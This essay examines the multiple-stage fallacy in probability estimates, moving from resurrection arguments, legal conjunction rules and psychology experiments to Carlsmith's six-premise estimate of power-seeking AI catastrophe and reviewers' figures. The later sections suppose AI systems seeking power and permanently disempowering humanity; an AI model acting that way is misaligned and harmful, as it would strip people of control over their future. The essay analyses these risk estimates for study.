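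The philosopher Thomas Crisp revived the objection in 2009 in a form that allows for new evidence. As Lydia McGrew describes it, Crisp accepted that the testimony could make God's existence more probable but doubted that it could do so by much, because nobody knows how likely such testimony would be if some god existed. If the testimony were twice as likely with a god as without one, it would raise a 50% probability that God exists only to 67%, and the resurrection could be no more probable than that.

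McGrew replied that people can often judge a ratio without knowing either of its parts. She imagines that she has never heard of Croatia and gets an email from a Croatian who wants to discuss philosophy. She has no idea how likely a Croatian would be to write to her, and the chance may be only one in a million. But such an email would be far less likely if there were no Croatians, so she can be confident that Croatians exist.

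The dispute then depends on how strong the testimony is. Swinburne suggested that evidence of the kind we have about Jesus would have a probability of 0.1 if God had become incarnate and 0.001 if not, a ratio of 100 to 1. If the incarnation starts with a probability of 25%, that ratio raises it to 97%, which is also the figure that a review of *The Resurrection of God Incarnate* gives for Swinburne's final result. Crisp saw no principled reason to prefer 100 to 1 over 2 to 1 or 5 to 1, which would raise the 25% to 40% or 63%. Choosing between these ratios takes historical work on how the testimony arose, which no general principle about long arguments can replace.

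One attempt to reverse the dwindling goes wrong. Portugal (2012), in *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs*, imagines a sceptic who gives Christianity a 10% chance and then takes Plantinga's first three steps as evidence for it. The probability climbs to 45%, then 81%, then 91%. Portugal compares the steps to fingerprints on a murder weapon, but a detective has found the fingerprints, and the sceptic hasn't observed that God exists or would make a revelation. On Portugal's figures, there is an 8% chance that all three steps are true, and a 91% chance of Christianity if they are. Together these contribute about 7 percentage points to the probability of Christianity. The other 3 come from cases in which at least one step is false, so the overall probability is still 10%.

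### Two elements at 70 percent

Courts seem to tell jurors to treat a probable claim as established and reason from it, which Plantinga said nobody may do. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must prove each element of a claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which courts explain as more likely than not. The elements of negligence include that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Jurors who find carelessness more likely than not treat it as established and go on to causation.

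The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the difficulty in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). If each of two elements of a claim has a probability of 0.7, the plaintiff has proved both. But if the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.49, so the claim is more likely false than true. With three independent elements at 0.6 each, the probability that all are true falls to 0.216.

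The first case makes little practical difference. If a hundred plaintiffs had claims with a probability of 0.49, letting them all win would produce about 51 mistakes, and letting them all lose about 49. With three elements each at 0.6, the figures are about 78 and 22. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, which defends the courts' practice, says that most law professors had never thought of combining the elements until someone showed them the paradox.

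In *The Conjunction Problem*, Schwartz and Sober (2017) list several proposed solutions. Some scholars would change the rules of probability. Cohen proposed a different kind of probability for use in court, in which a conjunction is as well supported as its weakest part. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) instead uses a logic in which statements can be partly true. In the usual version, "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two, so if two elements are each true to degree 0.7, the claim they make up is also true to degree 0.7.

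This rule suits vague descriptions better than uncertain facts. If a man is fairly tall and fairly heavy, it makes sense to call him fairly "tall and heavy". But a driver either went through a red light or didn't, and the jury is unsure which. For two tosses of a fair coin, the rule would give two heads a score of 0.5, and anyone who bet on two heads at those odds would soon lose money.

Another answer is to keep ordinary probability but drop the assumption that the elements are independent. If the first element has a probability of 70%, the whole claim is more likely than not as long as the probability of the second, given the first, is above about 71.4%. Learning that a driver was careless would then only have to raise the probability that the driver caused the crash from 70% to 72%, and in many real cases it probably does at least that. But if each element has a probability of 60%, the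 conditional probability would have to exceed about 83%, so dependence doesn't remove the problem in every case.

Courts could also require the whole claim to be more likely than not. If jurors conditioned correctly, this would minimise mistakes, but it would make claims with more elements harder to prove. If the elements were independent and equally likely, a plaintiff would need to show a probability of about 71% for each of two elements, or 84% for each of four. The result would also depend on how the law classifies each fact. *My Muddled Musings about L.J. Cohen's Conjunction Paradox* (2010) points out that a fact can count either as part of the plaintiff's claim or as a defence. Suppose the defendant was careless and the plaintiff hadn't agreed to take the risk, each with an independent probability of 70%. If the plaintiff must prove both, the claim fails at 49%. If the defendant must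 prove that the plaintiff agreed, that defence fails at 30% and the plaintiff wins.

Jurors might instead compare the two sides' stories. If two independent elements each have a probability of 0.7, the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.49. The defendant could say that he was careless but did no harm (0.21), that he caused the injury without being careless (0.21), or that neither element is true (0.09). The plaintiff's story is more than twice as likely as any of these. But the defendant should win if any of them is true, and together they have a probability of 0.51. Making the defendant choose one would abandon the principle that defendants don't have to offer an account.

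*Conjunction and Aggregation* suggests that on a panel of judges, voting on the outcome can substitute for the product rule. Suppose one of three judges finds only that the defendant was careless, another finds only that the defendant caused the harm, and the third finds both. If they vote on each element separately, both pass two to one. If they vote on who should win, the plaintiff loses two to one. Voting on the outcome therefore protects defendants from some weak claims, but only when the judges doubt different elements.

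### Chains and cables

In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that philosophical reasoning should form a cable rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. The cable's fibres, he said, can be very thin if there are enough of them and they are closely connected. A chain of uncertain steps can be even weaker than its weakest link. In Plantinga's table, for example, the lowest figure is 0.6, but the product is 0.21.

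In a cable, several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Millican notes that another witness's testimony usually makes it more probable that an event happened, even if the witness is only 51% likely to tell the truth. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely, and 55 such witnesses independently give the same answer, that answer is about 90% likely to be right.

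Millican illustrates two kinds of chain with an accumulator bet and a message passed from person to person. An accumulator pays only if every prediction in it comes true. With four predictions, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of winning is 66%. A message that passes through four people, each 90% reliable, also has a 66% chance of arriving intact. But a garbled message can still be true. If garbled messages are true half the time, the message that arrives has about an 83% chance of being true.

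The requirements for an event and the elements of a legal claim work like the accumulator, because one failure makes the whole false. The steps of an argument usually work like the message, because a bad step removes the argument's support for the conclusion but doesn't refute it. Plantinga's list contains both kinds. The resurrection is a requirement, because a central part of Christian belief is false if Jesus didn't rise from the dead. The claim that God raised him to endorse his teachings is a step in an argument, because the teachings could still be true if God raised him for another reason.

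Most serious cases combine chains with cables. A plaintiff has to prove every element of a claim, and may call several witnesses for each. Unlike extra elements, extra witnesses can make the claim more probable, but only if they aren't all repeating one another. Lydia McGrew (2020), in *A Cumulative Case for the Resurrection of Jesus of Nazareth*, acknowledges that Jesus's disciples knew each other and were in contact when they testified, but argues that treating their testimony as independent can still be reasonable. That depends on whether their contact made agreement more likely mainly if the story was false, or just as much if it was true. If all 55 witnesses are repeating what one of them said, the probability that they are right is 51%.

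## Experiments on estimating a probability in parts

The charge of fallacy includes the testable claim that people who split an outcome into stages and multiply the probabilities tend to get answers that are too low. By the early 1970s, psychologists were studying how people judge the probability of events made up of several parts, and in the simplest experiments people's answers were too high.

### Seven red marbles

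In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between bets on drawing marbles from bags. One bet paid out if a single marble from a half-red bag was red. Another paid out if seven marbles in a row from a 90% red bag were red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of paying out was about 48% (0.9⁷). They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a 10% red bag, although that bet had a 52% chance of paying out.

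People therefore overestimated the chance of seven successes and underestimated the chance of at least one success in seven tries. Their choices show the direction of the error but not its size, because an error of three percentage points would be enough to produce them.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to anchoring, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting too little. Here the starting numbers are 90% and 10%, and the right answers are far from both. They found the same habit in arithmetic when they gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. This makes the answer too low when multiplying whole numbers,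 but too high when multiplying probabilities, because each further probability makes the product smaller.

People also overestimate the probability of conjunctions outside games of chance, which forecasts rarely resemble closely. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981), Beyth-Marom tested both unique and repeated events, with and without causal links between them. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, and all the strategies led them to overestimate.

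These results don't directly contradict Yudkowsky, because the participants judged the probability of the whole event intuitively. He was criticising people who assign a probability to each stage and multiply. Anyone who knows that the bag is 90% red and multiplies correctly will get 48%. They would make the error Yudkowsky describes only if they misjudged the bag. If they thought it was 80% red, they would get 21%.

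Writing down the separate probabilities seems to help. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that people still overestimated the combined probability after more experience with the separate events, but that memory aids showing the separate probabilities reduced the error. This supports the sceptics' reason for making lists, at least when the parts are well known. An unaided guess about a plan with many likely steps will tend to be too optimistic.

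### Bets that need every leg to win

Sports betting offers a test with real money. A parlay, known outside America as an accumulator, wins only if every one of its predictions, or legs, comes true. Whelan (2026) reports in *Compounding an Edge?* that bettors in New Jersey lost 19.2% of the money they staked on parlays in 2025, compared with 4.9% on other bets. The average American parlay has about five legs.

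The bookmakers' profit margin is enough to explain the difference, even if people don't overrate conjunctions. If each leg returns an average of 95.1 cents on the dollar, a parlay with five independent legs returns about 78 cents (0.951⁵), a loss of 22%. Someone who judged every probability correctly and bet for fun would lose about that much.

Better evidence comes from comparing bettors' predictions with their results. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, surveyed frequent bettors three times over two months and checked their predictions against their betting accounts. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. The gap was much larger among people who bet on parlays. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Bettingʼs Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the sample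 size as 444 and reports that parlay bettors expected only slight losses. Participants remembered their past losses reasonably well but expected to do better in the future.

These results fit Bar-Hillel's, but they don't show that bettors combine probabilities badly. Optimistic people may be drawn to parlays. Bettors could also multiply correctly but start from estimates that are too high. Someone who thinks each of five legs has a 52.5% chance, when the true figure is 50%, will overestimate the parlay's chance of winning by about 28%. The participants predicted their overall returns rather than the chance of each leg, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

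There is also a reason not to expect sceptics about AI to make the same mistake. Bettors choose legs they think will win, whereas sceptics usually list requirements they doubt. If people err towards what they already believe, bettors will overestimate the combined probability and sceptics will underestimate it.

Bookmakers also have to estimate the probability of conjunctions, and multiplying can mislead them because many parlays now combine related events from a single game. In Whelan's example, a quarterback who throws three touchdowns makes it more likely that his team will win by ten points. Suppose two such events each have a 50% chance and happen together 35% of the time. A bookmaker who multiplied the two probabilities would put the chance of both at 25% and might pay $4 for each dollar staked on a winning bet. The bookmaker would then lose an average of 40 cents per dollar staked.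 Bookmakers typically avoid this by simulating the game many times and pricing the combination as a single bet.

### What people leave out of a list

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to set out the ways a system could fail. For an experiment in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start. The full version had seven main branches, including the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three branches.

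Despite knowing a great deal about cars, the mechanics moved only about half of the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", where all of them belonged. They assigned the rest to the branches they could see, and so gave too little weight to causes that the tree didn't name.

This affects lists of requirements in two ways. A requirement such as "some way of getting hardware" is a catch-all, and someone who has just been thinking about nanotechnology and manipulation will probably underrate the other ways of getting it, which makes the outcome look too unlikely. A list may also leave out ways to fail, which makes the outcome look too likely. Adding an entry for "anything else" corrects only part of either mistake.

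*Fault trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it into two, while adding detail to the tree otherwise made little difference. Robert Clemen and Craig Fox later found something similar when they asked people to estimate the chance that the next top-ranked business school would be one other than Wharton (described in Fox, Bardolet and Lieb 2005, in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*). Mentioning Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in the question didn't raise the estimates, but asking for a separate estimate for each school did raise the total.

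### Why listing routes raises an estimate and listing steps can lower it

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects. *Support Theory* (1994) treats a judged probability as belonging to a description of an event rather than to the event itself. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If H is one hypothesis and A is the alternative, the judged probability of H is

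s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. Describing a hypothesis in more detail, which psychologists call unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind and increases its support.

For example, people gave a higher probability that someone had died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. They may have taken the longer wording as a hint that these causes were common, so the researchers also ran a test in which the question could not give such a hint. They had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%. Doctors at Stanford made the same kind of error about a hypothetical patient.

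Unpacking an event into the ways it could happen therefore tends to raise its judged probability. Listing required steps can lower it, because each step is also a way to fail. Suppose someone gives a plan a 60% chance of success because success has a support of 6 and failure a support of 4. If a critic then lists particular things that could go wrong, all of which the person already knew about, the support for failure might rise to 7, and the judged chance of success would fall to 6/13, or 46%. If an enthusiast instead listed ways to succeed that the person already knew about, and this raised the support for success to 9, the judged chance would rise to 9/13, or 69%.

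Assigning each step a probability can lower the estimate further, because small doubts about many steps combine into a large doubt about the whole. But listing steps doesn't always lower an estimate. In the Linda experiments, people judged a description more probable when it included an added detail, because the detail fitted Linda's character. Steps that follow naturally from one another may likewise make a story more convincing to someone who reads it as a whole. The estimate is more likely to fall when the person stops at each step to consider how it could fail.

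Yudkowsky called Kaufman's list of ways for cryonics to fail an "unpacking" trick. The experiments confirm that such a list can change people's answers, but not that their answers were better beforehand. If someone gives a plan a 60% chance of success before seeing a list and 46% afterwards, at least one answer is wrong, and support theory can't be used to tell which. The mechanics neglected missing branches, which is a reason to think the first answer may have overlooked something.

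### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen's explanation for why separate branches matter is another one, that people start by giving every listed possibility equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their paper, *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), reports five studies that fit this account, including one with leading experts.

The experts were members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose field includes eliciting probabilities from people. They estimated the number of members the society would have in five years by dividing 100% probability among five ranges. For half of them, "more than 1,000" was a single range. For the others, four of the five ranges were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

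MBA students, who had studied probability, did the same for two stock indexes. They estimated the chance that each index would end the year at 4,000 or below, with those values presented either as one of four ranges or as three of the four. On a scale from 0 to 10, their median knowledge was 7 for the American NASDAQ index and 0 for the Jakarta index.

To estimate the strength of the pull, suppose that each answer is a weighted average of the equal share and what the person really believes:

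answer = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief

For the society, the equal shares were 20% and 80%, so the answers should differ by 60w percentage points. They differed by 15, which makes w 0.25 and the underlying belief about 9%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each question. The figures are rough because the answers are medians.

| Question | One range: equal share and answer | Several ranges: equal share and answer | Weight on equal shares |
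|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 20%, 12% | 80%, 27% | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ ends at 4,000 or below | 25%, 25% | 75%, 50% | 0.5 |
| Jakarta index ends at 4,000 or below | 25%, 25% | 75%, 75% | 1 |

The median answers about Jakarta reflected only the number of ranges on the page. Knowing more about the subject reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Forecasters of unprecedented AI systems have no record to draw on, so their estimates may resemble the answers about Jakarta more than those about NASDAQ.

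A single required step usually has two possible outcomes, happening or not happening, so the equal share is 50%. Giving that share a weight of even 0.25 would turn a belief of 95% into an answer of about 84%, which is enough to more than halve the product of six such steps. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages, the same figure that someone who knew nothing about them would have given. He knew a lot, so the match may be a coincidence.

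The wording of a question can change how many possibilities people have in mind. Fox and Rottenstreich asked students at the University of Chicago about the coming week's weather, using two wordings that mean the same thing unless days tie for hottest. The median answer was 30% when the question was whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day, but 15%, close to one in seven, when it was whether the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday.

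They found a similar difference when people had some evidence. Seventy-three participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job applicant's chances. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested one winner among several candidates. A forecaster might similarly give a higher probability to harmful AI goals when asked only whether the goals are harmful than when "harmful goals" is one of five kinds of goal on a list.

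Those samples were small, but a much larger replication supports most of the findings. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. The weather and recommendation-letter effects appeared again, but were weaker. Another study had seemed to show that wording affects real bets, but they found no consistent support for it. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counts seven of eleven measured effects as smaller than the original but in the same direction, and two as indistinguishable from zero. The wording of a question therefore affects people's probability estimates, though probably less than the early experiments suggested.

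### When splitting makes an estimate more accurate

People's answers depend on how a question is divided, but that doesn't show that dividing it makes them less accurate. In 2001 the psychologist Donald MacGregor reviewed research on estimating quantities in parts and concluded that it helps most when the quantity is very large or unfamiliar, so that a direct guess could be wildly wrong. It can make estimates worse when the estimator already has a good idea of the answer but is unsure about the parts. He also warned that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

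A simple calculation shows why the direction of the errors matters. Suppose an estimate is the product of four numbers, and a person's guess for each is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, guesses that are too high will partly offset guesses that are too low. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5², or 2.3, because the typical error on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of parts. If all four guesses are too low, the product will be too low by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. For someone whose direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 3, splitting the estimate makes it more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

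One person usually estimates all the probabilities in a list of requirements, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Averaging the estimates of people with different outlooks should help more than having one person add more requirements. Splitting an estimate is also more useful when records exist for the parts, as in Kaufman's online shop example.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers have reason to worry about multiplying probabilities, because one cause can make several parts fail. Suppose a power station has two backup pumps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. Multiplying gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a mistake by the same maintenance crew, the chance is at least 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high.

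Engineers call this common-cause failure. Adding a third pump of the same kind makes the miscalculation worse, because multiplication now gives 1 in a billion, while the real chance that all three fail is still about 1 in 10,000 if the shared cause disables them all. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant at once.

The failure of every backup is a conjunction, and ignoring a common cause makes it look much too improbable. Supporters of the universal-tool view accuse sceptics of this error. If general intelligence would let an AI defeat several safeguards in the same way, multiplying their separate failure rates understates the danger. But to make the accusation convincing, supporters would need to look for the shared cause and estimate how often it occurs, as engineers can with the pumps. In that example, the shared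 cause accounts for only a tenth of each pump's failures.

### Long chains remain untested

No published study seems to have collected long chains of conditional probabilities from forecasters and compared the products with what happened. The experiments with marbles and fault trees show particular errors people make, but not how these errors combine when someone estimates the probabilities of six or ten stages, each assuming the earlier ones occurred. It is therefore unknown whether such products are usually too low, as Yudkowsky thinks.

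A test would need many chains. Suppose forecasters produced 100 unrelated chains, each with a product of 1%. If the products were right, about one of the outcomes would occur, and the chance of five or more would be less than 1%. If the true probability of each outcome were 5%, about five would occur. The forecasters would also have to estimate the same outcomes directly, because a product that is too low can still be closer to the truth than a direct estimate. And the outcomes would have to be known within a few years, which excludes many of those that people use long chains to estimate.

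## Estimates of AI catastrophe built from steps

People who fear an AI catastrophe also multiply probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity, with terrible results for its future. Carlsmith, who worked at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, split this claim into six premises, gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied them.

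The premises concern AI that can plan, understands what it would gain from power, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all the premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
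| Building it so that it won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises.

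In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but modest increases would be enough to bring the product to 10%, such as raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

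### Too many premises or too few

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and named three possible biases: updating too little on the earlier premises, avoiding very high probabilities, and treating optional premises as required. Yudkowsky had warned about all three.

He accepted that his estimate has the last of these problems. Someone might build the dangerous AI out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or put it to use by accident. His estimate is therefore a lower bound, like Plantinga's product.

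Removing any one premise may change the estimate only slightly. One critic thought that AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build it. Removing the premise about incentives and keeping the other figures raises the estimate only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object more broadly to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one formula for every kind of catastrophe. People could do great harm with an AI that has hardly any autonomy, so a low figure for autonomy would understate that danger.

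Carlsmith also warned that using very few premises, or guessing the answer directly, can hide how many things have to happen. To check his result, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The third premise combines the damage, its growth and the catastrophe. Someone who had never seen these listed separately might give it 50% and would get 11% for the whole argument.

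The shorter version covers every case the longer one does, so its probability should be at least 5.1%. The gap is far smaller than Carlsmith's uncertainty. He also rewrote the premises as ways for things to go well and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He didn't think these checks removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

### The reviewers' figures

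Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review Carlsmith's work, and twelve of them agreed to have their comments published. The table shows estimates from ten of these reviewers, with the six premises shortened. Reviewers could give an overall probability that differed from the product of their probabilities for the premises.

| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Safety is hard | $1 trillion of damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
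|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
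| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |

The other two were an anonymous computer scientist, who gave less than 0.001%, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who gave more than 77%. The median of all twelve is about 3%, but Soares's figure is more than three million times Thorstad's. Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because two of the six figures in that row are 0.1% and 0.5%. The other four multiply to about 4%.

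The separate figures also show disagreements that are not visible in the overall estimates. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace doubted that people could build the AI by 2070 but thought it would probably do great damage if they built and used it. The engineer was nearly sure that people could build it but doubted that it would do so much damage. Taking the higher of their two figures for every premise gives 34%.

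Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He said this seemed a bit low, probably because he hadn't allowed properly for the fallacy. Of the remaining 23% chance of survival, 15 points come from the chance that nobody will be able to build the AI in time.

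### Pessimists about one premise and the next

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), the essay on correlated stages discussed earlier, used these reviews to test whether people who give one premise a high probability tend to give the others high probabilities too. It converted each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which going from 1% to 2% is a much larger change than going from 50% to 51%. It left out the anonymous computer scientist and spread Soares's combined figures over the premises they covered.

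Reviewers who thought safety would be hard also tended to expect humanity to lose power. The author suggested that a belief about whether change is gradual or sudden could explain both answers. Similarly, someone who thinks people rarely resist strong incentives may expect companies both to build the AI and to use it recklessly.

The author advised readers to put almost no trust in the statistics. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the correlations aren't independent because they all use the same people's answers. Repeating the calculation for the ten reviewers in the table and the first five premises gives positive correlations for eight of the ten pairs of premises. The correlation between "safety is hard" and "loss of power" is 0.91, but it falls to 0.68 without Thorstad, whose figures for both are extremely low.

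These are correlations between people's opinions, not between events. A reviewer can give high figures throughout and still have conditioned correctly. But the correlations matter to anyone unsure which reviewer to believe. Suppose someone considers the nine reviewers who answered all six questions equally likely to be right. One way to combine the reviewers' figures is to average them for each premise and multiply the averages, which gives 5.6%.

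That method makes the same mistake as multiplying the overall chances of Trump's six stages, because reviewers who thought the early premises likely should have more influence on the later figures. Once the first four premises have come true, Kokotajlo and Lifland together should have 59% of the weight, up from 22% at the start.

| Premise | Simple average of nine reviewers | Average weighted by how well each reviewer predicted the earlier premises |
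|---|---|---|
| Possible | 62% | 62% |
| Incentives | 67% | 64% |
| Safety is hard | 52% | 62% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 58% | 66% |
| Loss of power | 53% | 74% |
| Catastrophe | 84% | 94% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

The correct answer is twice the naive one. An easier way to calculate it is to average the nine reviewers' products. The second premise moves the other way because the reviewers who most expected the AI to be possible were generally less convinced that people would have strong incentives to build it. The result depends heavily on one reviewer, Kokotajlo, without whom the average of the products is about 7%.

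### Survival as the thing with requirements

Suppose a cautious forecaster gives every step of any plan or disaster an 80% chance. If catastrophe requires six steps, the forecaster will put its probability at 26%, but if survival requires six steps, the forecaster will put survival at 26% and catastrophe at 74%. The forecaster has the same evidence and is equally cautious in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of which outcome is broken into steps.

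People kept telling Soares that he seemed to treat catastrophe as a small target that humanity could reach only through a precise series of steps. He replied that survival is the small target and that ruin happens by default. He put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) within our lifetimes above 90%, and listed sixteen things, in three groups, that need to go right for humanity to survive.

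Some of the conditions concern the state of the world. There has to be some way to use an early AGI to prevent other AIs from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know about it, accept it and have enough time. Governments must not interfere. Other conditions concern research, where people working on safety have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of this work before they have an AGI to study. The rest concern the organisation itself, which has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and avoid splitting up or leaking its technology.

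If each of the sixteen steps has a 95% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 44%. An average of about 87% brings it down to 10%, so Soares's conclusion doesn't require any step to be unlikely.

He anticipated the objection that he was now committing the "dual" of the multiple-stage fallacy he had warned others about. He agreed that the steps are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the rest. He said his estimate of survival couldn't fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, no matter how many problems he listed.

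But he thought that chance was small. He said that during the COVID pandemic the American government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use such equipment. He also observed that technical researchers and people in policy each tend to assume the other group will solve the problem.

This answer makes his argument depend less on the number of requirements and more on the chance that humanity will prove highly competent about AI. Suppose that chance is 10%, and that a highly competent humanity would have a 70% chance of meeting all sixteen requirements, while a less competent one would have almost none. The probability of survival is then about 7%. Adding another sixteen requirements might lower the 70% to 60%, which would reduce the probability of survival only to about 6%. By contrast, if the requirements were independent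 and each had an 87% chance of being met, doubling the list would cut the probability of survival from 11% to about 1%.

Soares has therefore replaced a long list with one main variable, much as the universal-tool view does with general intelligence. Evidence about competence would test his view better than disputing the sixteen items one at a time. Carlsmith offered some evidence on the other side. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build far less nuclear power, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have mostly avoided human cloning. He expected a serious AI accident to lead to new laws and safety standards too, though he wasn't sure they would be enough.

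The list also includes steps that humanity might be able to skip. Soares conceded that a good enough technical solution could make up for a badly run organisation, and that someone might create digital copies of human brains before anyone built AGI. A commenter named other ways his whole model could be wrong: deep learning could stall for decades, regulation could cripple AI research, or making AI safe could prove easy. Another commenter gave these probabilities of less than 5%, 10% and 10%. Together they could add at most 25 percentage points to the chance of survival, but that would be a large increase for someone whose estimate starts below 10%.

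The same commenter doubted that any list of this sort could justify near-certainty. People are sure that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine because known laws of physics rule out every design, including those nobody has imagined, not because they have listed many ways for one to break. No such law supports Soares's list. The person who replied agreed that this was a good argument against a probability of ruin above 95%, but not against one above 50%.

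In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland made the related argument that Carlsmith's framing, which asks how humanity could avoid a catastrophe, may lead people to underestimate the risk. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The two questions differ because humanity could get to 2070 without a catastrophe and still be in danger. A forecaster who counts that outcome as a success will see more ways to succeed, and fewer requirements, than one who asks for lasting safety.

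### The fallacy in reverse

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. Suppose ten routes to a disaster can't occur together and each has a true probability of 3%, for a total of 30%. Someone who estimates 6% for each will get a total of 60%, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

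The writer thought people rarely do this sum explicitly, because there are usually too many routes to list. They more often say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and leave the listener to infer that it must be probable. This mistake is harder to catch than a sceptic's because there are no numbers to recalculate. Marcus gave numbers for his eight conditions, so a reader can change them and see how the result changes.

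As the writer pointed out, a disjunctive argument isn't wrong just because it has many routes. For it to be wrong, someone must have overestimated the chance of some routes or, if they can occur together, overlooked how much they overlap. Soares's argument can be tested the same way, because saying that any of sixteen failures would cause a catastrophe is the same as saying that survival requires sixteen successes. Underestimating a step's chance of success therefore means overestimating its chance of failure.

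Correlation also affects the two arguments in opposite directions. When the steps are positively correlated, they are more likely to all hold than the product of their unconditional probabilities implies, which makes catastrophe more likely in Carlsmith's argument and survival more likely in Soares's. Someone who appeals to correlation against one argument but not the other needs a reason for treating them differently.

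### Hands, birds and composition

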